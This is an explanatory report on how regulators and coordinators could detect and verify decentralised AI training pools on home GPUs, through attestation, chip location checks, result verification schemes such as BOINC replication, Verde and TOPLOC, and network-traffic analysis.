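To protect privacy, the phone services give only weak evidence that devices are distinct. App Attest makes a new key for each installation, so one phone can look like several, although Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys a device has recently produced. A TPM's permanent key, by contrast, distinguishes one PC from another. At io.net, TPMs could have shown how many PCs the suppliers had connected, but not whether those PCs had the GPUs they reported.

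Attestation can prove that a device runs a particular program, but this may not show what the device is computing. An unmodified BOINC client runs whatever jobs its project sends, so an attestation of the client would look the same for protein folding and AI training. To distinguish them, the verifier would also need measurements of the job's own program and, for a training run, probably of its data and settings.

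Attestation can rule out other programs on a device only if the verifier knows every program the device can run. An employer can come close by configuring office PCs to run only approved programs and using attestation to confirm that the restriction is in place. Home PCs run whatever their owners install, and no verifier could keep a list of approved values for all that software.

None of these systems can show that an unattested device is idle. A gaming PC that sends no attestation may be switched off, too old to support it, or running an unsupported operating system, or its owner may have refused to take part. It may also be training a model at full load. Even a device that passes a check can start work an hour later, and its owner may have another machine that was not checked. Showing that a device is idle would require a continuous record of what its graphics card did, which is closer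 to metering than to attestation.

### Who attests to whom

Attestation works best for a coordinator because the coordinator can turn away any device that fails. Node-0 had a basic version of this, a check on the integrity of members' code that Snewin describes as "a weak form of verification". Snewin's example of what could go wrong is a member sending random updates, which take less computation to produce than real ones. Any such check that isn't backed by a hardware key relies on software that the member controls. Pluralis could hardly have required more, since the consumer cards in Node-0 didn't support attestation themselves. Snewin expects later versions to check the work itself and to tolerate some bad contributions.

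A regulator has no comparable leverage, because a pool can run without the regulator's approval. If the pool is open, its coordinator could pass on the attestations it collects, which might show how many genuine machines took part and which version of the software they ran. Members of a concealed pool have no reason to send a regulator anything, so the regulator would need a manufacturer to build reporting into its devices and a law to make it compulsory.

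Owners whose devices were pooled without their knowledge would probably be glad to help detect the pool. A TPM could show them that something had altered their start-up software, but it usually wouldn't measure a program that starts later, like ESEA's bitcoin miner. An ordinary list of running programs would be more useful to them.

Confidential computing can also hide what a pool computes. Its main purpose is to keep a workload secret from the machine's owner, so a pool with a hidden purpose could use it to prevent members from finding out what their hardware is doing. An inspector who seized a member's machine would face the same obstacle. Gaming PCs can't be used this way today, but a marketplace for rented server cards could offer this protection as a selling point.

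### Checking where a chip is

*Chip location verification* means establishing from a distance where a chip is. Its supporters mainly want to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. In the leading method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds puts an upper limit on the distance, d:

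d ≤ c × t / 2

Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer as long as the attestation key stays in the chip. This method could often show which continent a chip is on, but not which house it is in. Slow home connections make it less precise, since every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

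IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from a policy research institute, judged this method feasible and relatively cheap to add in software. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by a Georgetown University research centre in September 2026, also prefers this method, supported by physical inspections, and expects it to produce useful leads. But it calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

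No general system of compulsory location checks exists yet. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their own chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips against diversion. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows several methods, including site audits, certification by the companies that control the chips, and timed signals. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga, one of the bill's sponsors (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), starts with a government assessment of which mechanisms would work. In December 2026, the House's annual defence bill included the Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. Congress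 had not yet passed the bill.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

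The Act might cover some gaming cards. It defines covered chips by export category, and PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* notes that the original bill's categories included the RTX 4090. But the committee text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies to exported chips and chips transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover a card sold to an American gamer. Location is also poor evidence of a pool, since 35,000 pooled gaming cards in 35,000 homes would all be in expected locations.

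### Limits built into chips

Some researchers want chips to record or restrict their own use. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A tamper-resistant meter would provide better evidence, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Gaming cards that people already own would not have the meter.

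A meter on each card would not reveal a pool by itself. If 35,000 cards split a run of 10^25 FLOP, each performs about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At the rate it works during the run, a single card would need more than 9,000 years to reach the EU threshold. To detect the pool, someone would have to collect the readings and work out which cards belong together. A limit low enough to stop each card's share would also stop many hobbyists and researchers who use one card heavily.

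Limits on communication between chips would work even less well against pools. One proposal would cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte per second. That would hamper a conventional data centre, but the cap is more than 130 times the typical home upload speed, and developers of decentralised training already design for much slower links. Another proposal, offline licensing, would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. This could stop a pool of GPUs that had the mechanism built in, but only if gamers needed licences too.

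The most ambitious design, a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to check and record what the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes it for the most powerful chips, suggests that consumer GPUs could probably be exempt, and accepts that small amounts of computing would remain outside the system. Research on overseeing models after training has a similar gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds commercial technology already in use for 15 of 20 possible mechanisms, but its ratings cover major commercial providers, and it treats consumer hardware as a limit on coverage.

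### The privacy dispute

Compulsory attestation would affect every owner of a gaming PC, almost none of whom would belong to a concealed pool. In the simplest form of attestation, each PC would regularly send the authorities or a company a permanent identifier and a record of its software, and the connection would reveal its internet address. Intel took a much smaller step in 1999, when it gave the Pentium III a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel left the feature out of later processors.

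The best-known recent dispute concerned Web Environment Integrity, which four Google engineers proposed in 2023. It would have let websites request a signed verdict on whether a visitor's browser and device were genuine, to help keep out bots and cheats. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, objected that restricting which software people can use would harm the openness of the web. Other critics feared that websites would shut out people with unusual browsers, modified phones or ad blockers, and that the companies issuing the verdicts would decide which software was acceptable. Google dropped the proposal that November in favour of a narrower one for media embedded in Android apps.

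The engineers had considered a safeguard called a holdback, in which browsers would randomly withhold the verdict from a small share of requests so that websites would have to keep serving visitors without one. A regulator searching for pools could not easily copy this, because a concealed pool could consist entirely of devices that send no attestation. Any exception broad enough to protect people with old or unusual machines would also cover the pool's devices.

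Attestation does not have to identify the device. *Direct anonymous attestation*, which TPMs have supported in some form for about two decades, lets a device prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without showing which one it is. The device can also give each verifier a different, stable pseudonym, so a coordinator could detect a PC that signs up twice, but two coordinators could not match their records to follow it between pools. Privacy Pass, an internet standard from 2024, uses single-use tokens instead. One company checks the device and signs a token without seeing its final form, and a website can later verify the signature but cannot trace the token to the device.

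These methods suit a coordinator, who needs to count members but not identify them. They would help a regulator estimate the size of a cooperating pool, but not find the people behind a hidden one. They also don't help owners whose devices can't attest.

Location checks also raise security and privacy concerns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required features would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, responds to fears of government surveillance by pointing out that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is less reassuring for homes than for data centres, because a company that tracked a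 gaming card would also have a record of roughly where its owner lives.

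## What result checking reveals

*Result checking* means testing whether members did the work they returned and did it correctly. Attestation doesn't cover this because it describes only the device. Coordinators check results to protect themselves, but the records could also interest a regulator.

Pools need these checks partly because home computers sometimes return wrong results. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* reports on a test application run on several thousand computers across the internet. Many of the machines produced occasional errors, so removing a few bad computers would not solve the problem. Some members also cheat. BOINC volunteers compete for credit and members of commercial pools earn money, so either can profit from inventing answers instead of doing the work. A few may want to ruin the computation.

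### How BOINC checks its volunteers

BOINC's basic method is *replication*, which means giving the same job to more than one computer. As Anderson describes it, the server takes these steps:

1. Send the job to two unrelated computers.
2. Compare the outputs. If they agree, accept the result and grant credit.
3. If they disagree, send the job to a third computer.
4. Keep adding computers until enough outputs agree or the job reaches its limit on copies.

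The server avoids sending one volunteer two copies of a job, so volunteers can't confirm their own fake results. Two volunteers who conspire can confirm each other's, but only when the server sends both of them the same job. If conspirators do 1% of a project's work and the server pairs computers at random, they receive both copies of about one job in 10,000.

Deciding whether two outputs agree can be hard, because processors and software libraries round numbers differently, and two computers that are both working correctly may return slightly different answers. Projects can supply their own comparison program, which accepts differences within a set tolerance. This fails for many physical simulations, in which a tiny rounding difference early on grows into a completely different outcome. For these, BOINC sorts computers into classes that should produce identical results, and sends further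 copies of a job only to computers in the same class as the first. Anderson calls this method *homogeneous redundancy*. A class may contain every computer with the same operating system and make of processor, or only those with the same processor model.

Jobs that nearly always have the same answer are easy to fake. Most large numbers aren't prime, so a volunteer in a search for primes could do no work, answer "not prime" every time and usually match the other computer checking the same number. Projects can prevent this by also requiring values from the middle of the calculation.

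Replication at least halves a project's capacity. *Adaptive replication* recovers most of the loss by checking proven computers less often. For each computer and program version, the server counts N, the number of consecutive jobs that replication has confirmed. The server replicates every job until N passes a threshold, then replicates jobs with a probability that falls towards zero as N grows. The counts are separate because some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their graphics card.

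Suppose the server checks each job with probability r and a member submits k fake jobs. If a check always exposes a fake, the chance of catching the member at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If 5% of results are checked (r = 5%) and a member submits 60 fakes (k = 60), the chance of catching at least one (P) is about 95%. A low checking rate is therefore enough to catch someone who cheats often, but it takes time. At 5%, a member submits an average of 20 fakes before one is caught, counting the one that is caught. Adaptive replication checks members with a long honest record less often. If r has fallen to 0.5% for such a member, the chance of catching any of 60 fakes is only 26%. Anderson maintains that the share of wrong results can stay low even with malicious volunteers, and most projects care more about that than about catching every cheat.

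### Spot checks with known answers

A coordinator can also slip in jobs whose answers it already knows. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, compared such *spot checks* with voting, in which the coordinator waits for several matching results. When a worker fails a spot check, the coordinator bans that worker and redoes all of their earlier jobs. Let f be the share of workers who are saboteurs, q the share of jobs that are spot checks, and n the number of jobs each worker does. However often the saboteurs cheat, the average share of wrong results that survive is at most about

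f / ((1 − f) × q × n × e)

where e is about 2.718. With f = 20%, q = 10% and n = 50, the limit is about 1.8%. The computation takes about 11% longer, whereas voting at least doubles the time.

Voting is better when the coordinator can tolerate very few errors, because each extra matching result divides the error rate again, but it is slow when many workers cheat. With 20% saboteurs, Sarmenta calculated that majority voting would slow a computation more than 32-fold to get errors down to one in a million. Combining voting with spot checks required only about a threefold slowdown in simulations with 200 workers.

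The combined method estimates how far to trust each worker. Suppose saboteurs fake a share s of their jobs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next result is wrong, from a worker who has passed k spot checks, is

s × f × (1 − s)^k / ((1 − f) + f × (1 − s)^k)

If 20% of workers are faulty and they return wrong results 30% of the time, a result from an unchecked worker has a 6% chance of being wrong. After the worker passes ten checks, the chance falls to about 0.2%. In practice the coordinator doesn't know how often faulty workers return wrong results, so it uses a cautious estimate and has other workers repeat a job only until the remaining chance of error is small enough.

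Banning saboteurs works only if they can't rejoin under a new identity. If they change identity every l jobs, the limit on errors becomes roughly f / (q × l). With q = 10%, changing identity every ten jobs brings the limit back up to f, so the spot checks no longer guarantee fewer errors. The fake GPUs at io.net showed how easy it can be to create new identities. Sarmenta's partial remedy is to treat every vote as a spot check on the workers who took part. In simulations, this brought the error rate below one in a million with a slowdown factor of a little over 2.5, even without bans.

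*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) addresses paid work, where participants have a reason to claim credit for work they skipped. In its approach, the coordinator hides known answers inside an ordinary job. If the job is to search a range of inputs, the coordinator secretly computes the results for a few of them and asks the participant to report which inputs produce those results. When the calculation is hard to reverse, the participant has to work through the range to find those inputs.

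### Checks built for AI work

Plain replication is poorly suited to AI training. It doubles an already large amount of computation, and two different graphics cards often produce slightly different results because they add numbers in a different order. Cryptographic proof that a member ran the right program would be ideal but is far too slow to produce. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one existing method would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Developers have therefore tried checks that need less computation.

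Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, still use replication but make disagreements cheap to settle. A client gives two or more trainers the same starting model, data and settings. If their final models differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong:

1. Each trainer sends hashes of snapshots of the model saved during the run.
2. The referee finds the first snapshot on which the trainers disagree. The trainers rerun the stretch before it with more frequent snapshots, and repeat this until only one training step is in dispute.
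3. The trainers send a hash for each mathematical operation in that step, and the referee finds the first that differs.
4. If the trainers disagree about the operation's inputs or its place in the model, the referee can settle the matter from the earlier hashes and the client's instructions. If they disagree about its output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

With 20 snapshots at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run. The referee needs about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

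The method requires honest trainers to get exactly the same result, so the developers wrote a library that fixes the order of additions on every card. With the order fixed, training a model of about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the weaker T4. Two trainers together would therefore use 3.3 times the computing of a single ordinary run on the A100, or 9.5 times on the T4. On the RTX 3090, a gaming card, large matrix multiplications took 60% to 70% longer.

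Verde guarantees that the referee accepts the right result if at least one trainer is honest, but it gives no measured error rate. If all the trainers submit the same false result, no dispute arises and the referee doesn't check it. The library as published in 2025 also handled only one GPU per trainer and 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large runs spread a model over many GPUs and mostly use 16-bit arithmetic, so it could check small pieces of a pool's work but not a large training run.

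TOPLOC checks *inference*, the use of a trained model to generate text. This matters for pools like INTELLECT-2, whose members generate practice answers for training. A dishonest member could run a smaller model to save money, or alter the prompt. To guard against this, the member's software records some of the model's final *activations*, the intermediate numbers used to pick the next word. It takes the 128 largest at every 32nd token and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the same model and compares the activations, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. For a 13-billion-parameter model, fingerprinting took about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

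Ong and colleagues tested the method on several models, using A100 chips and RTX 4090 gaming cards, and found no false alarms and no missed changes. The method allows up to 38 mismatches among the 128 values. Honest runs produced at most 28, while runs with a short added instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. However, the researchers set the limit after analysing error statistics from these same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than one on fresh data would be. They also expect slight fine-tuning of a model and minor edits to a prompt to be much harder to detect. The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it chose the words.

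Templar's *Gauntlet* doesn't ask whether members followed instructions, only whether their work helped. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its first use, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In each round, every member submits an update, Δ, which is a set of proposed changes to the model's parameters, θ. A validator measures the model's *loss*, L, which is its prediction error on sample text, before and after applying a scaled-down copy of the update:

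score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here β is a small scaling factor. A positive score means that the update improved the model. Members could copy one another's updates, so each also receives a unique portion of the training data. A member who trained on that portion should improve the model more on it than on randomly chosen text, so comparing the two improvements over many rounds exposes members who didn't. Quicker checks penalise members who submit late, use the wrong format or work from an outdated copy of the model.

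Scoring takes little compute because the validators test only a sample. They could fully score five members in each round, but the system merged the updates of the top 15, so at least ten of the merged updates were accepted on the basis of their senders' earlier scores. Lidin and colleagues do not report how often cheats are missed. They simulated three members, and the scores correctly ranked the one who used twice the usual data first and the one who was three rounds behind last. They acknowledge that some malicious members may escape notice and that a single harmful update can be merged before its sender's score drops. To limit the damage, the system rescales updates so that no member can dominate.

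In 2026, Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet for Covenant-72B, a model 60 times as big as the earlier one. The model's respectable test results suggest that cheating did no serious harm, but the results could look the same if nobody had tried to cheat.

*Proof-of-learning*, proposed in 2021, uses snapshots of the model as evidence that training took place. The trainer saves them during the run and shares them with a verifier, who reruns the segments in which the model changed most. The method assumes that honest training usually changes a model in small steps. The verifier repeats only part of the run, but the trainer has to store many copies of the model. Arun and colleagues point to many practical attacks and think the method may be suitable only for low-value tasks. If a forger can produce convincing snapshots, an error rate measured on honest runs would be a poor guide to how well the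 method detects cheating.

### What an outsider can learn from the records

A log of validated work puts an upper limit on a pool's output. A BOINC project's published credit gives a loose limit because when two computers do the same job, both earn credit. If a project replicates every job, its useful work is at most half the work it credits. The limit also holds only if the coordinator logs every job. If the coordinator leaves some out, the total is only a minimum, and if the coordinator invents entries, the total is worthless.

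Logs for individual members can show which of them contributed most. Snewin reports that Node-0 had 303 active participants, of whom 78 contributed more than an exaFLOP (10^18 operations) each. The other 225 therefore did at most 2.3 × 10^20 operations in total. By the six-times rule, the whole run took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations. If both figures count operations in the same way, about a quarter of the participants did at least 86% of the work. An investigator estimating the capacity of such a pool could concentrate on its largest contributors.

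Gauntlet's records are unusually open. Validators post members' scores on a blockchain, and members publish the keys for reading their online storage, so other people can download updates and score them independently. Still, Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that members of the first run had processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, or roughly 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Members were free to process more data than the standard script did, and the scores measure how useful an update is, not how much computing produced it. The member count doesn't show the amount of computing either, because the payment formula squares the scores to encourage someone with ten GPUs to register as one strong member instead of ten weak ones.

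### Joining a pool to see what it computes

A researcher who joins as a worker can inspect the tasks and may discover a purpose that the logs don't show. *Distributed Deep Learning Using Volunteer Computing-Like Paradigm* (Atre, Jha and Rao, 2021) describes a system built on BOINC's software in which every training task contains the model's architecture, a copy of its parameters, part of the training data and the code to run. The developers tested it on rented cloud machines, but a volunteer's computer would receive the same files. A researcher could count the parameters, read the sample data and see from the code what the model is supposed to learn. If they could also estimate the size of the full dataset and the number of passes over it, they could work out the training compute.

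Members of a pool that generates text would learn even more about its purpose, because they normally need the prompts as well as the model. A member of Node-0 saw less, because each card held only one stage of the model and most stages exchanged activations with their neighbours instead of handling text. A researcher could tell from the software and the size of the stage that the pool was training a language model and roughly how large the model was, but would find it much harder to work out what the training text was about.

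One worker also sees only a small sample of the tasks. If a pool mixes jobs with a hidden purpose into ordinary ones, the earlier formula gives the chance of receiving at least one, with r now standing for the hidden share. If 1% of jobs have a hidden purpose, a researcher who completes 300 has about a 95% chance of receiving at least one. This assumes that the coordinator distributes jobs at random, and the researcher would still have to recognise the unusual ones. If the coordinator reserved sensitive jobs for trusted members, the sample would be misleading.

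Joining a pool works best when the pool is open, though operators of open pools usually state the purpose anyway, or when its purpose is hidden but it accepts strangers. There seems to be no published case of a researcher exposing a hidden purpose this way. Operators of a concealed pool can refuse strangers, and confidential computing could prevent even genuine members from reading their tasks. A pool of unwitting participants may be easier to enter, because a security analyst who obtains the software can run it on an isolated machine and record the jobs that arrive. Those jobs may still be too small or too generic to reveal their purpose.

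### Whom the checks protect

Result checks protect the coordinator against members who return bad results, but they don't protect the public against the coordinator, who chooses the tasks, decides what counts as a correct answer and usually keeps the logs. Comparing two outputs works equally well whether the job simulates a protein or trains a model that someone should have reported. BOINC gives members some protection by using hashes and digital signatures to show that a program came from the project, but a signature doesn't show that the project has described the program honestly.

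A regulator could adapt some of the checks to test a coordinator's declaration. The coordinator would hand over snapshots, data and settings, and the regulator would rerun randomly chosen segments of the training run. Verde's procedure could settle a dispute between the coordinator and an independent trainer who had repeated part of the run. These checks could give fairly good evidence that the declared data and settings produced the declared model, and therefore that the declared training compute was about right. They would not show whether the pool had also trained other models.

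The coordinator of a concealed pool makes no declaration that investigators can test. The coordinator probably still checks members' work, since members may have faulty hardware or lose interest, but can keep the logs of these checks as private as the membership list. Investigators who obtained the logs might learn which devices took part, how much work each one did and perhaps which program they ran.

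### Why mining has a public measure and training does not

Anyone can estimate the total computing power behind Bitcoin, including that of miners who tell nobody what they are doing. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the ledger. Each miner repeatedly changes a number in a proposed block and hashes the result, until a hash falls below a target that the network's rules set. No known shortcut beats trying one number after another. The network states the target as a *difficulty*, D, and a miner needs on average D × 2^32 attempts to find a block. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts D to keep the average interval near ten minutes. The total rate of hashing, H, is therefore approximately

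H = D × 2^32 / 600

At a difficulty of 10^14, the network performs about 7 × 10^20 hashes per second. Luck affects how quickly miners find blocks, but over 2,016 blocks it typically throws this estimate off by about 2%.

The estimate includes hijacked computers, because their hashes produce blocks at the same rate as anyone else's, but it doesn't identify them. The gaming PCs that ESEA secretly used for mining in 2013 added to Bitcoin's total hash rate, but nobody could have picked them out from the difficulty.

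The measure works for mining because every attempt has the same chance of success, anyone can verify a winning hash almost instantly, and miners have to publish their blocks to get paid. But a developer training a model can keep every intermediate result private and benefit from the finished model without releasing it. Even a published result would be hard to convert into a number of operations, because better data or a better method can produce an equally good model with much less computing.

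BOINC's credit comes closer to a common measure, and Anderson notes that volunteers can already earn at least one virtual currency for BOINC computing. But relying on credit means trusting whoever runs each project's server to grant it honestly. Checking a protein simulation takes more computation than checking a hash, and work that a coordinator never reports doesn't appear in the credit total.

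## Finding pools in network traffic

The coordinator of a concealed pool can keep its logs private, but the members must still exchange data over networks that others own. Internet providers, universities and large employers routinely record which addresses communicate with each other. Whether those records can reveal a pool depends first on what data its members must send to do the work.

### What a training pool has to send

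Chips in a data centre exchange results after every training step, often less than a second apart. Home connections are too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years at typical home upload speeds. Developers of decentralised training therefore let participants work alone for longer between exchanges, or split the model so that each participant handles only part.

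The best-known method of working alone is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each one sends the difference between the copy it started with and the copy it now has.
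4. The pool averages these differences, updates the shared model and starts again.

In the main test, eight participants trained a 150-million-parameter model and synchronised every 500 steps. The model performed slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same amount of computing, and training it took 500 times less communication. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Developers can therefore choose the interval fairly freely, so a detector can't rely on participants synchronising at one fixed interval.

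Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-1, its 10-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that each participant was a group of eight data-centre chips that computed alone for about 38 minutes and then synchronised with the others. The median synchronisation took 103 seconds when all participants were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. Someone watching one participant's connection would have seen a large transfer every 40 to 46 minutes. A fainter signal came from the message each participant sent to a central server every two seconds to show that it was still running.

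The same run would look different on home connections. The time a participant needs to upload its share is roughly

t = 2 × P × b / s

where P is the number of parameters, b the number of bits sent for each, and s the upload speed. The factor of two arises because participants pass on both partial sums and finished averages. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits per parameter, so at a typical home speed of 60 megabits per second each upload would take about 44 minutes. A home pool that alternated computing and uploading in this way would spend more than half its time uploading. Short bursts with long silences between them would appear only if the model were smaller or the pool compressed its updates more.

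Lidin and colleagues compressed much harder for Covenant-72B. Participants sent only the largest 1/64 of their changes, at 14 bits each, so an update for the whole model was about 2 gigabytes. In each round, they computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds on average. But each participant also downloaded the others' updates, which came to about 30 gigabytes in an average round, or 2 terabytes a day. Very few homes download that much. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second, but 30 gigabytes would take eight minutes at that speed, not 70 seconds, so they may have meant megabytes.

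*Layer splitting* produces a steadier stream. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each device holds a few of them and passes its activations to the device holding the next layers. Snewin reports connections as slow as 80 megabits per second in Pluralis' Node-0 run. Without compression, one passage of about 4,000 tokens would produce 563 megabits of activations at each boundary between devices, which would take more than five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Pluralis redesigned the model to shrink the activations about a hundredfold without losing information.

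Avraham and colleagues give enough detail about Pluralis' 2026 run to estimate the traffic a provider would have seen. About 15 machines shared each middle stage, and the whole system processed 170,000 tokens per second. If every compressed transfer was a hundredth of its original size, an average machine in those stages continuously received about 55 megabits per second and sent about 37. About every 16 minutes, machines holding the same layers also averaged part of their parameters, which added a burst of about 1,450 megabits. This traffic totals about a terabyte a day, more than many households use in a month. The machines also had to accept incoming connections, which few home computers do.

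| Run | Rhythm | Traffic per participant | Where most of it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 38 minutes of computing, then 2 to 8 of synchronising | About 20 gigabytes sent per round | Other participants |
| Covenant-72B | 20 minutes of computing, then 70 seconds of communicating | About 2 gigabytes sent and 30 received per round | A commercial storage service |
| Pluralis' 2026 run | Continuous, with a burst every 16 minutes | About 37 megabits per second sent and 55 received | Programs that route data between stages |

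Only the last of these runs used mainly consumer cards, and even its slowest machine could download at 213 megabits per second. The volumes in the table are estimates based on the published designs, because none of the developers released traffic recordings.

Pools that generate practice answers, like INTELLECT-2's, send much less data because the answers are text. But their members must download each new version of the model, which is 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. Many members will download it at about the same time.

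### What a network operator records

A *flow record* is a network operator's log of who sent how much to whom and when, without the content. A typical entry contains the two internet addresses, the port numbers (which hint at the type of program), the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. Encryption hides none of this. An internet provider can match a home's internet address to a customer, but the record usually covers the whole household, so the provider can't tell a gaming PC from a television.

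On busy links, operators often log only a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000. Large transfers are still easy to see. A 2-gigabyte update consists of about 1.4 million packets, so about 1,400 would appear in the sample. INTELLECT-1's reports are sent every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. If each is a single packet, the sample would contain only about 43 a day, too few to show that they were sent at regular intervals.

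### Contact with a known coordinator

The simplest method is to look for homes that contact an address known to belong to a coordinator. Anyone can learn an open pool's address by joining. An analyst who has an unwitting pool's software can record where it connects. A concealed pool's address is harder to obtain without a member's help.

An address that contacts a pool's authorizer isn't necessarily a member of the pool. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that tried to join the 2026 run, but only 208 ever got in. The run was usually full, and rejected machines kept retrying, so a few dozen addresses produced about 100,000 requests a day. An investigator who counted every address that contacted the authorizer as a member would have misclassified two-thirds of them.

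The method also fails when the coordinator uses a service that millions of other people use. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, which also delivers a large share of the world's websites. An internet provider would have seen only large transfers to Cloudflare. Cloudflare could much more easily have noticed that a group of customers kept downloading from one another's storage.

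Researchers have had more success with hidden cryptocurrency mining, because most miners use the same protocol, Stratum. A miner keeps a connection open to a server, which sends small jobs and receives small answers. Russo, Šrndić and Laskov's *Detection of Illicit Cryptomining Using Network Metadata* (2021) describes XMR-Ray, a detector that reconstructs the likely sequence of Stratum messages from flow records and compares it with examples of mining. In their experiments, which also included a run on a large university network, it caught 98.94% of mining traffic with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and recognised servers not in its training data. Even a 0.05% rate can produce many false alarms when an operator screens millions of homes.

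A training device sends far more data than a miner, which would make its traffic easier to notice. But the three training runs in the table used three different systems, and none of them has a standard like Stratum, so a detector built for one system might miss another.

### Many homes with the same timing

When a pool synchronises, its members have to communicate at about the same time, and a provider can look for homes that do so repeatedly. Suppose each member uploads for two minutes every 45 minutes. That makes 64 busy minutes out of the 1,440 in a day, or a share p of about 4.4%. If two unrelated homes upload for equally long at random times, the number of minutes in which both are busy is on average

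1,440 × p² ≈ 3

Two members of the same pool would overlap for nearly all 64 minutes. Chance would almost never produce such a match, even among the billions of possible pairs on a large network. Innocent programs such as cloud backups and software updates could produce one, because they also run on common schedules, so the provider would still have to find out what the matching homes were doing.

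BotMiner, which Gu and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented in 2008, deals with this problem by requiring a second sign. It looks for *botnets*, networks of infected computers under one person's control. BotMiner groups machines with similar traffic, separately groups machines that do something suspicious, such as sending spam or scanning for victims, and flags those that fall into matching groups. In a test that combined traffic from eight botnets with recordings from a campus network, it detected all eight and wrongly flagged at most about 0.3% of the ordinary machines.

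That result is weak evidence for AI pools. A computer that trains a model doesn't send spam or attack anyone, so BotMiner would have no second sign to use. An investigator could look for another sign, such as heavy uploads at night from homes that rarely upload anything, but nobody has measured how many innocent homes would match.

The method can still work when a large pool is spread over many providers, though less well. If 35,000 members were spread evenly over 100 providers, each provider would still have 350 homes with the same traffic rhythm. But a small pool can escape notice. Pluralis' 2026 run never had more than 63 outside contributors connected at once, and they were spread around the world, so many providers would have had only one or none.

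### Peer-to-peer structure

In some pools, members send most of their traffic directly to each other rather than through a central server. Their pattern of connections differs from that of ordinary browsing, where most homes contact a few large services and rarely each other.

BotGrep (Nagaraja and colleagues, 2010) detects peer-to-peer botnets by following random paths through a map of who contacted whom. In a tightly connected peer-to-peer network, these paths quickly reach all the members but seldom leave the group, so the program can separate the group from the rest of the internet. The researchers inserted artificial botnets into real traffic from an internet provider's main network, and BotGrep found most of the bots with few false alarms. Structure alone doesn't distinguish a botnet from a lawful file-sharing network, so investigators need outside evidence about at least some members.

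Zhang and colleagues (2011) looked for machines that run peer-to-peer software for long periods and share many of the same contacts. On a campus network, their system detected all of a small set of machines infected with the Storm or Waledac botnet, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Both studies used botnets whose members were already known. They show that the methods can work, but not how often the methods would miss a pool with a new design.

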